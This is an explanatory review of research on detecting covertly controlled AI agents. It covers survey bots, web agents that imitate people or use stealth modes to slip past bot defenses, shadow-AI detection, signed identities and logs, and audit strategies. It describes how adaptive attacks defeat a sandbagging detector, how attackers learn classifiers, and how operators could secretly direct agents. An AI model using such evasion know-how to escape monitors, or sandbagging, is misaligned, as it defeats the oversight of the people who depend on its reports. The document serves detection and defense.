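A signal can survive a controller who adapts because it is hard to imitate, because removing it would defeat the controller's purpose, or because the controller cannot influence it.

The cost of imitation can change quickly. *Social Bots* (2017) argued that the cheapest approach at the time was to automate a bot's behavior and have people write its posts and conversations. Language models have since made writing cheap as well. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents each completed an online survey 40 times. The commercial models and services cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey, and three agents that ran entirely on the researchers' own computer cost only electricity.

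Written answers still separated these agents from 3,242 human respondents better than timing or ratings did. The cheapest agents came closer to human timing than the commercial ones did, but they wrote less like humans. These are differences between group averages, so they do not show how reliably a researcher could judge a single respondent. Nobody had tuned the agents to pass the checks, and text signals can fail badly when somebody does. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, two rounds of adaptation cut the AUC of a text-based sandbagging detector from 0.978 to 0.560. The other detectors in that paper faced only fixed attacks.

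A signal is harder to remove when removing it would defeat the controller's purpose. A controller who wants one supplier to win more contracts eventually has to change who wins them, however human or ordinary the agent's timing and wording become. The controller can still settle for a smaller effect, because under the square root law a small number of interventions can stay hidden. The observer also has to guess the purpose before knowing which choices to watch.

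Signals outside the controller's influence include a key that only another company holds and a log on somebody else's server. Which signals qualify depends on who the controller is. An outsider who hijacks an agent usually cannot edit the operator's logs, but an operator who secretly directs the agent can.

### Web agents that imitate people

Two studies tested how well web agents can imitate people. In one, *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser, and compared them with simulated bots and with people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. They also recorded 1,274 sessions at four further levels of imitation, the highest of which used mouse movements recorded from real people. Their classifiers detected every agent session at every level.

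The classifiers had trained on many of the sessions without imitation, so the other 1,274 are the better test. With no misses in that many sessions, the true miss rate for agents like these is probably below 0.24%.

The signal came from Playwright, the software that operated the browser. A physical mouse produces a stream of small movements and wheel signals that Playwright does not, so the record looked artificial even when the cursor's path looked human. Removing the features that measured pauses made no difference, although Choudhary and colleagues had expected agents to reveal themselves by pausing while the model computed its next action. Their detector therefore recognizes a kind of automation software. They expect agents that control a browser by other means to escape it, but they did not test any.

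All the agent sessions used one family of models and one automation tool. The people solved puzzles with the mouse, while the agents filled in forms and read articles. Agent detection stayed perfect when the researchers removed features closely tied to the task, such as typing speed. But one of the remaining features was how often the mouse moved, which could also differ between solving a puzzle and reading an article. The bots were synthetic, with features drawn from assumed bell curves, and those assumptions affect the scores for separating bots from people but not the comparison between agents and people.

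A perfect detection rate can be misleading. A classifier that used only the straightness of the cursor's path also caught every agent, but it did so by labeling every session an agent, and its precision was 33%.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues, 2026) tested six web agents on sites with various defenses against bots. OpenClaw got past every defense, as did Claude for Chrome with one of the two models tested. Some agents offer a stealth mode meant to hide automation, but it often made them easier to detect. BrowserUse, for example, passed Google's reCAPTCHA check in its normal mode and failed it in stealth mode. Stealth modes can change some browser properties but not others, which produces combinations that real browsers rarely have. Stealth did help Crawl4AI against one defense, which it failed in its normal mode and passed in both of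 its stealth modes.

Fayolle and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify which tool, if any, had made each visit. The classifiers were 60% accurate using only network addresses, 45% using only details of how the visitor set up an encrypted connection, and 93% using only browser properties. They were 99% accurate using all three. The human visits came from two of the researchers' own computers, so it is unclear how well the classifiers would separate agents from a wider range of people.

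These signals survived because a controller has to get many connected details right at once to produce a convincing imitation. They may not keep working, because the developer of a popular automation tool could fix the inconsistencies for every controller who uses it with one update.

### Programs that behave alike

An agent's behavior may not show whether it is covertly controlled. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) looked for AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. They define behavioral twins as two programs that behave identically but are different software or connect to different services. For example, one script might contact an AI model and run commands on the computer, while its twin runs the same commands but contacts a public software library.

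If β(a) is everything a detector can observe about the behavior of program a, and the detector f uses nothing else, then

β(a) = β(b) implies f(β(a)) = f(β(b)).

The detector must flag both twins or neither, however sophisticated it is.

Canale and Soulis tested 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless programs, three of which were twins of agents. Two simple rules flagged any program that kept a standard encrypted connection open and also ran commands. One caught nine agents and the other caught ten, but both also flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation, a false positive rate of 44%. Their own program, Agent Detector, also checks whether a connection leads to a known AI service. It caught every agent in at least three of five runs and flagged none of the harmless programs.

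This is good evidence that those two rules were inadequate, but weak evidence about Agent Detector's accuracy. All the tests ran on one computer. Canale and Soulis had also changed Agent Detector after it wrongly flagged one of the nine harmless programs. Even with no errors on the other eight, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 31%. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a detector with detailed timing data might separate agents from ordinary programs that resemble them.

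Identity checks can miss agents too. Agent Detector missed one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary and another that had finished before the scan. An agent that worked intermittently appeared in only 15 of 40 scans. Someone also has to update the list of AI services, which already had 184 entries.

The twin argument also applies to covert control. Suppose two shopping agents recommend the same product, one because it compared the alternatives and the other because its operator took a payment. Their recommendations could be identical, and both could use the same AI service, so Agent Detector would not distinguish them. An observer would need a record of their instructions to tell them apart.

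### What records can prove

Such a record is evidence of provenance, meaning where an agent's identity, access and instructions came from. The main kinds of provenance evidence differ in what they prove and whose help the observer needs.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public behavior | The agent differs from a baseline | The cause of the difference | Nobody |
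| Signed identity | Somebody with a particular key sent the request | Who directed the agent, and to do what | The agent's operator or developer |
| Access log | Which account or event started a run | Whether the account's owner was using it | The company that runs the harness or website |
| Record of instructions | What text the model received | Goals trained into the model, and anything missing from the record | The operator or the model's provider |

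An agent's operator or developer creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The private key is used to sign each of the agent's requests, and a website uses the public key to check the signature. Choudhary and colleagues point to a system from Cloudflare, a website security company, that lets agents identify themselves this way. Fayolle and colleagues found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests.

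A valid signature makes it hard to impersonate a known agent, but it doesn't show whether the key's rightful owner has given the agent secret instructions. A missing signature is also weak evidence as long as many honest agents do not sign. Fayolle and colleagues expect defenses to rely more on cryptographic proof, but warn against depending on bots to identify themselves.

An access log can show what started a run, which an outsider can only guess from timing. But after a leak like Moltbook's, a login may show only that somebody had the agent's token. A log is also only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it, so a copy held by another company is more convincing than a suspected controller's own.

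Records of an agent's instructions come closest to proving that an operator secretly directed it. The model's provider receives the whole context with each request, so it may hold a copy that the operator cannot alter. But if an operator divides the work among several providers, as MJ Rathbun's did, each has only part of the record. Keeping these records also puts privacy at risk, because they contain users' messages and documents. Agent Detector is designed not to read content, which protects employees but also prevents it from finding a secret instruction.

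None of this would reveal a goal trained into a model, because no instruction needs to mention it. The equivalent record for such a goal is the training data, which the developer would have to share.

### How an observer can respond

An observer who has to rely on behavior can keep the test secret, which works until the controller learns enough from being caught or passed to evade it. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek showed that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about an unknown linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, to construct attacks on it. They demonstrated this on spam data. Giving controllers less feedback should slow them down, but innocent operators would then struggle to contest a false accusation. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking the test's error rate.

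Choosing tests at random forces the controller to prepare for all of them. Suppose an observer picks one of five tests at random for each audit, and a controller can pass four of them but always fails the fifth. After ten audits, the chance of having faced the fifth at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Repeated audits also flag more innocent agents. If each test has a false positive rate of 1% and makes its errors independently, almost 10% of innocent agents will fail at least one of the ten audits. Each test also needs its own baseline, and rotating the tests doesn't help catch a controller who can pass all five.

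Several signals together are harder to defeat than one. No single check caught all nine of Rilla and colleagues' agents, but every agent failed at least one check. How the observer combines the signals matters a great deal. Suppose 1% of agents are controlled, and three independent signals each catch 50% of the controlled agents and falsely flag 5% of the rest.

| Rule | Controlled agents caught | False positive rate | Precision | Caught after the controller removes one signal |
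|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three signals | 87.5% | 14.3% | 6% | 75% |
| At least two of three | 50% | 0.7% | 41% | 25% |

A rule that flags an agent on any one signal loses a smaller share of its detections when the controller adapts, but almost all its flags are false. Requiring two signals gives much better precision, but loses half the detections when the controller removes one signal. Both calculations assume that the signals are independent, and often they aren't. Choudhary and colleagues could discard 15 of their 17 behavioral features without missing an agent, but most of the useful features reflected the same automation software. A controller who replaced that software might remove all of those at once.

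Longer observation helps if the controller keeps intervening. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) analyzes a game in which the attacker chooses a distribution of behavior and the defender chooses a test. At equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Under the paper's assumptions, the error for long records falls at the same exponential rate as in an ordinary test between innocent behavior and the attacker's preferred distribution. The paper leaves open whether the error always falls to zero.

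The main drawback of waiting for more observations is how long it can take, which depends on how the controller responds. In the earlier supplier example, cutting the share of controlled purchases from 10% to 1% raised the number of purchases the observer needed from 1,400 to 138,000. For an agent that makes 100 purchases a day, two weeks of observation would become nearly four years. In that time, changes in the model, the harness and the market would also change the baseline.

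Retraining can restore a detector once the observer has examples of the new behavior, as it did after random delays disrupted a model fingerprint. Those examples are hard to get outside research. Dalvi and colleagues gave their classifier an exact model of the spammer, and researchers who add a disguise themselves know which sessions contain it. An observer in the field has to find disguised agents with a detector that no longer detects them. If the observer labels agents as disguised because they fail the old test, the new examples will come mostly from controllers who did not adapt.

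There is little evidence on how these responses would work against covert control of agents. None of the web-agent, survey or company-computer studies let a controller and a detector take turns adapting. The 2025 auditing game ended before the people who built the sandbagging models could respond to what the auditors had learned. The repeated sandbagging test covered one text-based detector on small models, and only the attacker adapted.
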